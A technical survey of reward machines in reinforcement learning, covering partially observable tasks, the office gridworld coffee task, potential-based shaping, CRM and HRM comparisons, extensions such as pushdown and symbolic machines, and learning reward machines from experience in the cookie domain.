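# Reward specification for agents that cannot observe their progress on a task

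## Rewards that depend on history, and how progress becomes hidden

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent chooses an action, its environment moves to a new situation, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent chooses actions is its policy. Training changes the policy to maximize the total reward over one attempt at the task, called an episode. Someone has to program the rewards, even for a robot in the physical world (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020, *Reward Machines*). Writing that program is called reward specification.

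Specifying the reward for a task with a single condition, such as reaching a door, can take one line of code. Tasks with stages are harder because the right reward for an action may depend on what the agent did earlier, and the agent may have no way to see which stages it has completed.

### States, observations and the Markov property

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set S of states, a set A of actions, a probability p(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s′), and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1. A reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as an immediate one. The model assumes that the agent sees the current state, and that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, which is the Markov property. Under these assumptions the agent needs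 no memory, because a table that lists one action per state can be an optimal policy.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) does not assume that the agent sees the true state s. The agent instead receives an observation o with probability ω(o | s). *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents an MDP as the special case where the observation equals the state. Since one observation can fit several states, a good policy may have to depend on the whole history of observations and actions.

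An agent that knows all the probabilities of a POMDP can compress this history into a belief state, meaning a probability b(s) for every state. After action a and new observation o′, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) ∝ ω(o′ | s′) · Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, note that the problem becomes Markovian again when defined over beliefs, so an optimal policy over beliefs is also optimal for the POMDP. However, a reinforcement learning agent normally starts without the probabilities needed to compute those beliefs.

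### The coffee task

Much of the literature uses the same small example, the office gridworld, a simulated building of square cells in which the agent moves up, down, left or right. The coffee task is to visit a coffee machine and then the office. Reaching the office with coffee gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) describe a run on a 12-by-9 grid in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The agent starts in cell (4,6), with a coffee machine immediately to its left in (3,6) and the office two cells below in (4,4). It moves left, right, down and down, and receives a reward of 1. The agent is in cell (4,6) twice, and the correct action is left the first time and down the second.

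The agent always sees its exact position, but position alone is not enough to choose the right action at (4,6). A policy that always goes left from there moves back and forth between that cell and the coffee machine forever, and one that always goes down arrives at the office without coffee. An agent that chooses randomly between the two takes the short route only if it goes left on the first visit and down on the second, which has a probability of at most 1/4.

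The reward also cannot be written as a function r(s, a, s′) of cells and actions, because stepping from (4,5) into the office gives a reward of 1 on some occasions and 0 on others. A reward that depends on earlier events as well as the present state and action is called non-Markovian. The agent's movement around the grid is still Markovian.

### Reward machines

The obvious repair is to add a note to the state that says whether the agent has the coffee. A reward machine is a general way of keeping such notes. It is a finite-state machine that takes in events and pays out rewards, and each of its states stands for a stage of the task. The events are propositions, named facts such as "coffee" or "office" that are either true or false at each step. In the simple form that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, a reward machine over a set of propositions has five parts:

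- U, a finite set of machine states;
- u₀, the initial machine state;
- F, a set of terminal states, which end the task;
- δᵤ, a transition function, which maps a machine state and the set of propositions now true to the next machine state;
- δᵣ, a reward function, which maps the same two inputs to a number.

In the fuller definition, δᵣ depends only on the machine state and returns a reward function over (s, a, s′). A designer can then penalize a robot for the force it uses as well as reward it for finishing a stage, though the coffee task does not need this.

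The machine has no access to the grid. Its input comes from a labelling function L, which maps each step (s, a, s′) in the environment to the set of propositions that hold after it. In the run above, L((4,6), left, (3,6)) = {coffee}. The sequence of these sets over an episode is the trace.

For the coffee task the machine needs u₀ (no coffee yet), u₁ (coffee in hand) and a terminal state for success. "Coffee" moves it from u₀ to u₁ and pays nothing. "Office" moves it from u₁ to success and pays 1. In most versions the building also contains decorations, and stepping on one ends the episode with no reward. Any other event leaves the machine where it was. The example run goes through the machine like this:

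| Move | Cell reached | Propositions true | Machine state afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | (4,6) | none | u₀ | – |
| left | (3,6) | coffee | u₁ | 0 |
| right | (4,6) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4,5) | none | u₁ | 0 |
| down | (4,4) | office | success | 1 |

The two visits to (4,6) are now different pairs, ((4,6), u₀) and ((4,6), u₁), so a policy that takes the pair as its input can go left in one and down in the other.

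The reward is Markovian over these pairs. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s while the machine is in state u. The agent moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), and the labelling function maps (s, a, s′) to a set of propositions σ. The next machine state is δᵤ(u, σ) and the reward is δᵣ(u, σ). Both depend only on s, u, a and s′, not on anything earlier in the episode, so the pairs form the states of an ordinary MDP, and any standard algorithm can learn on it. The state space is larger, however. In the coffee task, the grid's 108 cells become 216 pairs, one for each combination of cell and unfinished stage.

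A reward machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward. With more states it can also express rewards that depend on history, but according to Toro Icarte and colleagues, it can separate histories only by patterns that regular expressions describe, such as sequences, loops, alternatives, and "do this without ever touching that". It cannot keep an unlimited count of how often the agent has visited a cell, because it has a finite number of states. It can count up to a fixed number, or track whether a count is odd or even. Noise in the reward is a separate problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as just enough memory to make the reward Markovian again, but notes that an ordinary reward machine outputs fixed numbers, so it cannot represent a reward that varies at random each time the agent receives it.

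*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced reward machines. It followed work that specified tasks in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "eventually coffee, and after that eventually the office". Several variants of this logic can be translated automatically into reward machines.

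### Extra reward for progress

If the only reward is a 1 at the very end, an agent that begins by wandering the office at random may go a long time without any reward to learn from. Designers are therefore tempted to reward progress along the way, which easily goes wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards a goal and did not penalise it for driving away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

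In Klassen's toy example, each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, which it can do forever.

The safe way to add such rewards is potential-based shaping. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, and adds the discounted change in potential to each reward:

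r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. They also proved that a bonus of any other form can make a previously suboptimal policy optimal, unless the designer knows more about the MDP. If the potential in the cyclist's case rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back now loses 4. The round trip loses 2, as it did without a bonus.

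The reason is that the potentials of intermediate states cancel. Over an episode, each one enters the sum of shaping rewards once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, provided terminal states have potential zero. That amount does not depend on what the agent does, so it cannot favour one policy over another. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as giving the learner different initial estimates of how good each action is.

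A reward machine supplies a potential with little extra work. Toro Icarte and colleagues treat the machine as a small MDP, compute the value of each machine state, and use the negative of that value as the potential. For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, the value is 1 after the agent gets the coffee and 0.9 before, so the potentials are −1 and −0.9. An agent that idles without coffee receives an extra reward of 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09 per step, while one that idles with coffee receives 0.9 × (−1) + 1 = 0.1. This difference nudges the learner towards the later stage.

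The cancellation is visible in these numbers, since three different runs all collect extra rewards with a discounted total of 0.9. Idling forever without coffee collects 0.09 + 0.081 + … after discounting. The four-move run in the table collects 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 1 before discounting. Breaking a decoration on the first move collects the full 0.9 at once. The paper acknowledges that this last case is awkward, because the learner is rewarded immediately for ruining the task. Lower potentials for bad endings would prevent this, but the theorem requires all terminal states to have the same potential. The guarantee covers only what is optimal in the end, not whether learning will be quick or sensible along the way.

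Shaping of this kind also assumes that whoever gives the shaping reward knows the agent's progress, such as the machine state, at every step. In one of the original test problems, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order on a grid. The potential depended on n, the number of flags collected so far, which the designers had added to the state.

### Memory without a specification

The main alternative asks for no machine and no propositions. A recurrent policy is a neural network with a memory, a list of numbers h that it updates at each step from the old memory and the new observation:

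hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, oₜ)

A further part of the network turns hₜ into action probabilities. One common design is the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, write its update as a mixture:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) · hₜ₋₁ + zₜ · h̃ₜ

Here h̃ₜ is a candidate for the new memory, and the gate zₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old memory the candidate replaces. The network computes both from the current observation and the old memory. One number in the memory would be enough to solve the coffee task. Its gate should open at the coffee machine to store a 1 and stay shut everywhere else. The number would then serve the same purpose as u₁.

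The network has to learn this rule through training, typically with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected and limits how much each update can change the policy. PPO with a long short-term memory, an older gated design, is a standard baseline, and *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts it as a strong one. Recurrent policies were once thought to perform worse than methods built for particular kinds of POMDP. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, traced much of that reputation to careless tuning. Their recurrent policy learned faster and reached higher final performance than the specialised methods on 18 of 21 environments.

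Storing the past is fairly easy. Wang and colleagues left the recurrent part of the network at its random starting values and trained only the layers around it. With PPO and a GRU, this cut the trainable parameters from about 1.39 million to 0.60 million. The frozen networks still recalled information over hundreds of steps and matched trained ones on most tasks. Some theory also supports this. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) constructed a linear memory that reproduces the logarithm of the belief state exactly, up to normalisation, when the hidden state changes deterministically.

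Even so, a policy may not learn to use its memory to track a task. A randomly wired network may well carry a trace of the visit to the coffee machine, but the layers that choose actions must learn to use that trace from the reward alone. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with frozen memories failed at exact counting, though that work used a different training algorithm.

### Where the machine state goes missing

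To act on the pair (s, u), an agent must know u, its true progress. Computing u requires the machine and the correct set of propositions at every step. An agent that has both can use standard methods, and some algorithms exploit the machine's structure to learn faster. The rest of the subject concerns agents that lack one or both.

Suppose the agent has reliable detectors for "coffee" and "office" but no reward machine. It gets a reward on some visits to the office but not others, and has to work out that the reward depends on getting coffee first. Toro Icarte and colleagues study this situation in *Learning Reward Machines*, where the agent searches for a machine that fits the traces it has collected. Their environments can also hide things, such as what is in the next room, so a useful machine has to keep track of facts about the world as well as stages of the task.

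An agent may know the reward machine but be unable to detect events reliably. For example, it knows that it must get coffee and then go to the office, but the cup has a lid and the dispenser is sometimes empty, so it can't be sure it has coffee. In the framework of Li and colleagues, the agent has no access to the labelling function and relies instead on an abstraction model, a fallible estimator such as an image classifier or a sensor. They prove that this problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose hidden state is the pair (environment state, machine state), so it makes sense for the agent to maintain a belief over machine states.

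A second theorem in the same paper establishes that if the environment is an MDP, showing the agent the true labels as well would not change the optimal behaviour. The agent sees every state, so its history already determines the labels, but it lacks the rule for working them out. If the environment is a POMDP, the history may not determine the labels, and no amount of learning will then reveal them. Progress can therefore be hidden because the agent has not learned to compute it, or because the information never reached the agent. More training or a better training signal can help in the first case, but in the second the agent needs to hedge or seek out the missing information.

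An agent may lack access to both the reward machine and the true events. Parac and colleagues study this setting, with an agent that learns a machine from noisy sensor readings. Having both problems at once adds a further difficulty, because sensor errors can make the recorded traces contradict each other. Suppose a sensor misses the coffee on one trip. The recorded trace then shows a visit to the office with no coffee before it and a reward of 1. Another trace, from a trip that really had no coffee, shows the same events and a reward of 0. A deterministic machine cannot produce both. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) makes the general point that when labels are wrong, there may be no reward machine that fits the observed rewards. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) starts with neither a machine nor a labelling function and tries to recover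 both from the states the agent passes through.

In the simplest version, the agent has only its observations and a single reward at the end. Parac and colleagues compare their method with a recurrent policy that has no access to a machine. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, isolates the problem by removing all noise. The agent watches a string of symbols, some of which it chooses itself, and earns a reward of 1 if a hidden machine finishes in an accepting state, for instance if the string contains an even number of 1s. The agent sees every symbol, so the history fully determines the machine's state. The open question is whether reward alone leads the agent to compute that state. A task in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes similar demands on memory. The agent has to find an invisible path by probing, and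 each wrong step sends it back without moving the path, so what it has learned exists only in its memory.

In all of these settings, somebody still knows what the task is and sets the reward accordingly. *WATERFALL* (Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues, 2026) also removes this assumption. Its example is a robot exploring a room before anyone has assigned it a job. A drawer holds an object, and neither the robot nor whoever wrote its reward knows the object exists until the drawer is open. Potential-based shaping helps little here, because it is hard to specify a potential over states nobody has seen yet. In the experiments, language and vision models write the reward as code, with no description of the task, and judge the results from frames of the agent's behaviour.

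## The office gridworld: learning when the specification and the progress are both visible

An agent with a correct reward machine and reliable event detectors can always determine which stage of the task it has reached. Its learning performance is the benchmark for agents that lack one or the other.

### The grid and its tasks

The office gridworld is 12 cells wide and 9 high. Walls divide it into rooms, and an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is. In the version that Parac and colleagues describe, all other moves go in the intended direction. There are eight propositions: coffee, mail, office, decoration, and the marked locations A, B, C and D.

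Toro Icarte and colleagues set four tasks in the office gridworld: deliver coffee to the office, deliver mail to the office, patrol A, B, C and D, and deliver both coffee and mail. The agent fails any of these tasks if it breaks a decoration. The last task needs a machine with four unfinished stages (nothing yet, coffee only, mail only, both), because the agent may collect the two items in either order.

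*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) makes the benchmark harder by adding maps of 12 by 12 and 15 by 15 cells, moves that sometimes slip sideways, and a task with seven stops: A, B, C and D, then mail and coffee in any order, then the office.

### How an agent uses a machine it can read

The baseline method is Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. In an ordinary MDP, the entry q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. With a reward machine the entry becomes q(s, u, a), because the right action also depends on the machine state u. After a step from (s, u) to (s′, u′) with reward r, the agent moves the estimate part of the way towards a better-informed target:

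q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α · [r + γ · maxₐ′ q(s′, u′, a′) − q(s, u, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. If the step ends the episode, the target is just r.

The baseline uses the machine only to look up the current stage. But an agent that can read the whole machine can also work out the reward the same step would have produced at any other stage. In 2018 Toro Icarte and colleagues used this idea in Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), which has a separate value function for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. Their 2020 paper recast the method as counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), in which the agent takes one real step, then replays it as if the machine had been in each of its states. QRM and CRM make identical updates when the values are stored in tables. With neural networks, CRM is much easier to program because it trains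 a single network that takes the machine state as an input, while QRM trains one network per machine state.

One such update in the coffee task occurs when the agent, without coffee, steps down from cell (4,5) into the office at (4,4). This example uses the 2020 experiments' settings of α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and an initial value of 2 for every estimate.

| Machine state | Next machine state | Reward | Target | New estimate for "down" at (4,5) |
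|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀, no coffee (real) | u₀ | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 2 + 0.5 × (1.8 − 2) = 1.9 |
| u₁, coffee in hand (replayed) | success | 1 | 1 | 2 + 0.5 × (1 − 2) = 1.5 |

Both estimates fall because they started higher than any reward the agent could earn, a common way to make untried actions look attractive. The estimate for u₁ should be exactly 1, and five such steps bring it to about 1.03. The agent has then learned the value of the last step of a delivery without ever having carried coffee. The baseline would have learned only that walking into the office does little to help an agent that still needs coffee.

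The replay is valid because the machine state does not affect how the agent moves. Stepping down from (4,5) leads to (4,4) with or without coffee, so every replayed step could have happened.

Hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines (HRM) instead learns a separate subpolicy for each transition in the machine, such as "get the mail when you already have the coffee", and a higher-level policy that chooses which transition to attempt next. The coffee-and-mail task has five transitions that change the stage. A subpolicy gets a bonus of 1 when it causes its own transition, on top of the normal reward. All the subpolicies learn from every step, as in CRM.

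HRM can converge to a suboptimal policy, even with tables and unlimited training. Each subpolicy is trained to finish its own stage as fast as possible, regardless of what comes next, so the coffee subpolicy goes to the nearest coffee machine even if another one would make the whole trip shorter. With tables, Q-learning over pairs and CRM both converge to an optimal policy, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. None of these methods has that guarantee with neural networks.

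The agent can also shape its rewards with the potential described earlier, the negative of each machine state's value. To compute the values, it sets them all to 0, then repeatedly replaces each with the highest sum of reward and discounted next-state value, until they stop changing. For the coffee-and-mail task with γ = 0.9, this gives 1 when the agent holds both items, 0.9 when it holds one and 0.81 when it holds none. Since the calculation ignores the grid, it treats each stage as one step long, however far away the mail is.

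### What the comparisons found

Toro Icarte and colleagues first trained agents on all four office tasks in rotation, with 60 independent runs per method. They measured the average reward per step, scaled so that an optimal policy scores 1. A policy scores 0.96 if it takes 104 steps where an optimal policy takes 100.

CRM quickly learned to solve all four tasks optimally and was far ahead of plain Q-learning. HRM learned faster than CRM at the start but levelled off below the optimum. Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM but made HRM worse, and the researchers could not determine why. When they trained agents on the coffee-and-mail task alone, CRM still did best, but its lead over Q-learning was smaller. Part of CRM's advantage with four tasks comes from reusing each step for all of them.

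The gap was much larger in a Minecraft-like gridworld, where agents gather materials and make objects in up to five stages. Across ten random maps, the researchers called Q-learning alone "hopeless". They also tried a continuous "water world", in which the agent must touch moving coloured balls in a given order. CRM again ended with the best policies, but shaping made every method worse when agents trained on all ten tasks together.

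Two tasks with a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, show when each method is useful. In one, the robot received a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, A and B. After training, CRM completed about 9 laps per episode and HRM about 6. The CRM robot learned to slow down before each turn, while the HRM robot ran to each point at full speed and overshot it. The baseline, DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, was no better than random after 30 million steps.

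In the other task, the robot had to pass four intermediate points and earned a reward of 1,000 only at a fifth. HRM did best, reaching the end in under 90 steps. CRM got there in 120 steps in some runs but was unreliable. CRM replays each step as if it had happened at other stages, which adds little when those stages would not have given a reward either, whereas HRM gives its subpolicies a bonus at every point.

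These comparisons count environment steps, but CRM and HRM do more computation per step. On the four office tasks, the average run took 2.9 seconds with Q-learning, 32.1 with CRM and 38.6 with HRM. In the water world with all ten tasks, the baseline took 3.1 hours, CRM 23.4 and HRM 37.1. The extra computation is worthwhile if experience is hard to collect, as it is for a physical robot, but less obviously so in a fast simulator.

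### Counting, nesting and retracing a path

A machine with finitely many states cannot count without limit or check that an agent has retraced a path of arbitrary length. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) adds a stack, a memory in which the machine can add or remove items only at the top. The paper's main example is a maze in which the agent has to find a treasure and leave by the same route. The machine puts each outward move on the stack. On the way back, the agent has to reverse the top move, which the machine then removes.

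If the agent sees the whole stack, its table of estimates can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. In this maze, it needs only the top item, which always determines the next correct move. An agent that saw only the top item solved mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, while one that saw the full stack solved only the smallest. In other tasks, hiding the lower items can rule out the best policy, and Varricchione and colleagues give a test for whether it does.

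They also tried counting reward automata, an earlier extension that uses counters. These solved only the smallest maze with ordinary Q-learning and none with counterfactual updates, because each step had to be replayed for exponentially many counter values. The comparison is somewhat unfavorable to counters, since the automaton had to store the path as one large number built up by repeated addition, and the experiment cut episodes off after a fixed amount of real time.

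A further test compared PPO using the stack machine with recurrent PPO. The agent had to touch eight numbered balls, then touch an "even" or "odd" ball for each of them in reverse order. On the smaller map, the agent with the stack machine succeeded almost from the start, while recurrent PPO improved but remained erratic. On the larger map, only the agent with the stack machine learned the task. Recurrent PPO had to learn from reward what to remember, whereas the agent with the stack machine could read that information from the stack.

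*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a specification written in a language designed for checking running software. Its rules can store values, so a single rule can require the agent to go as far south as it has just gone north. In the paper's test, the agent moves around a grid of letters. Cell A shows a number N, and the agent must then visit B, C, and finally D exactly N times. The agent learned the task for every N from 1 to 10.

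Counting automata failed when N was above 3 only because the researchers had defined them for numbers up to 3. The language's benefit is less work for the designer. For a task that branches on whether a count has reached M, an ordinary reward machine needs about M branches, while the new specification stays the same size as M grows.

The same paper compares visible and hidden progress most directly. Donnelly and colleagues fixed N at 1 and trained agents for 1,000 episodes with the same specification. Agents that could see the monitor's state, which serves as the machine state here, learned to succeed every time. An earlier system, RMLGym, computes rewards from the same kind of monitor but hides the monitor's state from the agent, and its agent did not learn the task reliably. The agents that saw the state also succeeded without extra rewards for progress, so those rewards do not explain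 the difference.

### Subtasks in any order

A finite machine can describe a task such as "collect these eight boxes in any order", but it needs a separate state for every set of boxes that might remain, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of boxes. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with coupled reward machines, which can be in several states at once, one for each remaining subtask.

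The agent learns one policy per subtask, so the amount it has to learn about moving around grows only linearly with the number of subtasks. To choose the order of subtasks, it records the fewest steps it has ever taken to finish the task from each state. If its fastest finish took 12 steps when it went to box 1 next and 10 steps when it went to box 2 next, it goes to box 2.

Levina and colleagues tested this on deliveries of two to eight boxes, coffee for two to six offices, and a water world with two to five balls, with ten random seeds each. Their algorithm learned fastest in all three. Ordinary reward machines ran out of memory with more than five boxes. In the water world, the order of the balls affects how best to approach each one, so the algorithm also gives larger rewards for subtasks in shorter episodes. Without that adjustment, it learned suboptimal policies.

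The delivery task also exposes a flaw in counterfactual updates. When the agent picks up a box, the box disappears from the map. If the agent later crosses that cell and replays the step as if it had not yet collected the box, it wrongly learns that the cell is empty. Replaying steps relies on the machine state having no influence on the environment, but here progress on the task changes the map. In this case, CRM can replay steps only for stages that the agent could still reach. Offices and coffee machines stay in place, so the problem does not arise in the office gridworld.

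### Machines without a labelling function

Each of these machines still needs a labelling function, which someone has to write for every new environment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) replace the labels with formulas over the observation. For example, a transition might require 2 ≤ x < 3, where x is the agent's horizontal position.

In a 15-by-11 version of the office, the agent had to visit two inner offices in order and return to its starting point, with rewards of 1, 2 and 10. The symbolic version of QRM reached the best possible score and matched ordinary QRM exactly, as expected, because the two algorithms become identical once each formula has a label. Q-learning without a machine did poorly, as did a deep Q-network that received the last 100 states, although these should have contained everything it needed.

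Krug and Neider also let the agent find the formulas and the machine. Whenever the current machine predicts the wrong reward, a constraint solver searches for the smallest machine that fits all the mispredicted episodes so far. This also led to optimal policies in the discrete office. In continuous environments the policies were good but not optimal, just as with a given machine. The formulas in these experiments were ranges for quantities such as position and speed. It is less clear how to write or find such a formula for a camera image.

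### Keys, doors and a stuck cart

Signal temporal logic describes how measured quantities behave over time, for example "the speed stays above 25 for 15 steps". It also gives the margin by which a statement holds. If the speed has to be above 25 and is 28, the margin is 3. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses such statements as the events that drive a reward machine.

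One of their tests uses MiniGrid, a library of gridworlds. The agent has to pick up a key and then open a door, but it sees only a 7-by-7 area around itself. The researchers trained PPO with and without the machine on grids from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12, five times each. On the largest grid, agents with the machine earned an average reward of 0.979 and took 27 steps, while plain PPO agents earned 0.197 and took 926.

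Plain PPO's mean and standard deviation are what one successful run and four complete failures would produce, so the average hides an all-or-nothing pattern. Plain PPO did just as badly on the smallest grid but matched the machine on the 7-by-7 grid, so with five runs per size, the effect of grid size is uncertain. The machine supplied both the rewards and the view of progress, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

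The logic adds little in the key-and-door task, since "has the key" is a yes-or-no event. It is more useful in a cart-pole task, where a cart must balance a pole while moving to region A on the left and then to region B on the right. The agent earned a reward of 2 per step after reaching A and 10 per step in B, and some agents stayed on the left and collected the smaller reward. The researchers added a second machine that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, counting from some point between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs then reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some runs without the second machine had stalled at around 800.

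### What the designer has to supply

The cart stopped halfway because its designers had specified a reward that favored stopping there. Reward machines make it easier to specify a task in stages, but they don't ensure that the specification captures what the designer wants. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a designer can still forget to penalize a harmful side effect, and the agent will then learn a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward.

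A person wrote or specified every machine in these experiments, except the symbolic ones that agents inferred. Most of the methods also assume that the labelling function is never wrong. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic for many real-world problems. They write that if a detector sometimes fails, it is unclear what the machine's next state should be.

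## The cookie, symbol and two-key gridworlds: learning the reward machine from experience

Most of the agents described so far received a finished reward machine and could see everything else that mattered. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues dropped both conditions in *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019, later published in an extended version). Their agent sees only part of its environment and has to build its own reward machine from experience. A labelling function lets it detect events such as pressing a button, but it has to work out which events are worth remembering.

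### Three rooms and a hallway

All three test environments are gridworlds with three rooms joined by a hallway. The agent can move in four directions, its moves fail 5% of the time, and it sees only what is in the room it occupies. The tasks are difficult because the hallway looks the same on every visit, but the right way to turn depends on what the agent saw elsewhere.

In the cookie domain, the orange room contains a button. Pressing it makes a cookie appear at random in either the green room or the blue room, out of the agent's sight. Eating the cookie gives a reward of 1, and the agent can then press the button again. If it presses the button before eating the cookie, that cookie disappears and a new one appears at random. Each episode starts without a cookie and lasts 5,000 steps, in which the agent should eat as many cookies as it can.

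Suppose the agent presses the button, walks to the blue room and finds it empty. The cookie must then be in the green room. But the hallway looks the same on every visit, so when the agent returns there, it has to remember that the blue room was empty.

In the symbol domain, the orange room shows one of three symbols and sometimes an arrow. The agent has to walk to the matching symbol in the room the arrow points to, or in either room if there is no arrow. Reaching the right symbol gives a reward of 1, reaching a wrong one gives −1, and either ends the episode. In the two-key domain, the agent has to reach coffee behind two locked doors. Each door needs its own key, and the agent can carry only one key at a time. The keys start together in the green room, together in the blue room, or one in each.

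### What the machine has to remember

The cookie domain has seven propositions. Four identify the room or hallway the agent is in, and the other three are "there is a cookie here", "the agent just pressed the button" and "the agent just ate a cookie". Toro Icarte and colleagues compare three machines over these propositions, all of which give the same rewards.

The smallest machine has one state and gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie. It predicts every reward correctly but is useless as a memory. Several other methods look for the smallest machine that fits the rewards. That makes sense when the agent can see the whole environment, but here they would return this one-state machine.

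Another machine allows an optimal policy with three states: press the button, check the blue room, and go to the green room if the blue one was empty. It doesn't need a state for "the cookie must be in the blue room" because the agent always checks blue first. A program searching directly for machines like this would have to find the best policy for every candidate, which the researchers thought would take too much computation.

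The third machine has four states and tracks everything the agent can know about the cookie's location. The chances in this table hold if the two rooms are equally likely.

| Machine state | Meaning | Chance of a cookie on entering green | Chance on entering blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | no cookie | 0 | 0 |
| u₁ | in green or blue, not yet known which | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| u₂ | in green | 1 | 0 |
| u₃ | in blue | 0 | 1 |

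Pressing the button moves the machine to u₁. From there, seeing a cookie in the green room or an empty blue room moves it to u₂, and seeing a cookie in the blue room or an empty green room moves it to u₃. Eating the cookie returns it to u₀.

This third machine is a perfect reward machine, meaning that the current observation and machine state predict the next observation and reward as well as the full history does. For every possible history,

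Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, uₜ, aₜ)

where uₜ is the machine state at step t. Any policy that is optimal over pairs of observation and perfect machine state is also optimal for the original POMDP, so the agent loses nothing by forgetting the rest of its history.

A perfect reward machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states, since the machine can then have one state for each belief. But the proof uses a separate proposition for every combination of action and observation, so it does not guarantee that a perfect machine exists for the events a designer has chosen to detect.

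### Scoring a machine by what can come next

Testing candidate machines against this definition would mean fitting a model of the next observation and reward for each one, which takes a lot of computation when observations are images. The researchers instead score machines only on which labels can come next, ignoring how often each one does.

The program runs a candidate machine along every recorded trace. For each machine state u and label σ, it collects N(u, σ), the set of labels that ever came next. It then looks for a machine, with no more than a chosen number of states, that minimizes

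Σₜ log |N(uₜ, σₜ)|

summed over all steps of all traces. This is the cost of predicting the next label by treating every label in the set as equally likely. A machine does well if its states narrow down what the agent could see next.

The hallway shows how this favours memory. Ignoring steps on which the agent stays in the hallway, a one-state machine has to allow for five labels next: the orange room, and the green and blue rooms each with or without a cookie. The penalty is log 5, about 1.61, each time. In states u₀, u₂ and u₃ of the four-state machine, the agent knows what the green and blue rooms contain, so only three labels can follow and the penalty falls to log 3, about 1.10. In u₁ the agent doesn't know what those rooms contain, so the penalty stays at log 5.

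With unlimited traces from an agent that keeps trying every action, any perfect machine within the size limit gets the best possible score. But a machine with the best possible score may not be perfect, as the paper shows with an example. An invisible force pulls the agent down, so "up" usually moves it down, and a button turns the force off. The agent should press the button and then go up to a cookie. A perfect machine needs two states, one for when the force is on and one for when it is off. But the button only changes how likely each move is to work, not which labels can follow, so a machine that ignores the button scores just as well as the two-state machine.

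The score also does not depend on rewards. After the search, the program sets the reward for each machine state and label to the average of the rewards recorded for that pair.

### Searching through the machines

A reward machine with 10 states and 20 labels has 200 transitions, each with 10 possible destinations, so there are 10²⁰⁰ candidate machines of this size.

To reduce the work, the program first deletes consecutive repeats from the traces, which shortens a million steps in the cookie domain to about 49,000 labels. It rarely matters whether the agent spent four steps in the hallway or eight, but deleting repeats would lose information in a task where it did. The program also merges traces that begin the same way into a tree, because any deterministic machine must treat their shared beginnings identically.

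Local search starts from a random machine and evaluates all its neighbours, the machines that differ from it in one transition. It moves to the best neighbour and repeats until none is better, then restarts from another random machine. It keeps the best machine found across all runs. The 2019 version used tabu search, which moves to the best neighbour not on a list of recently visited machines.

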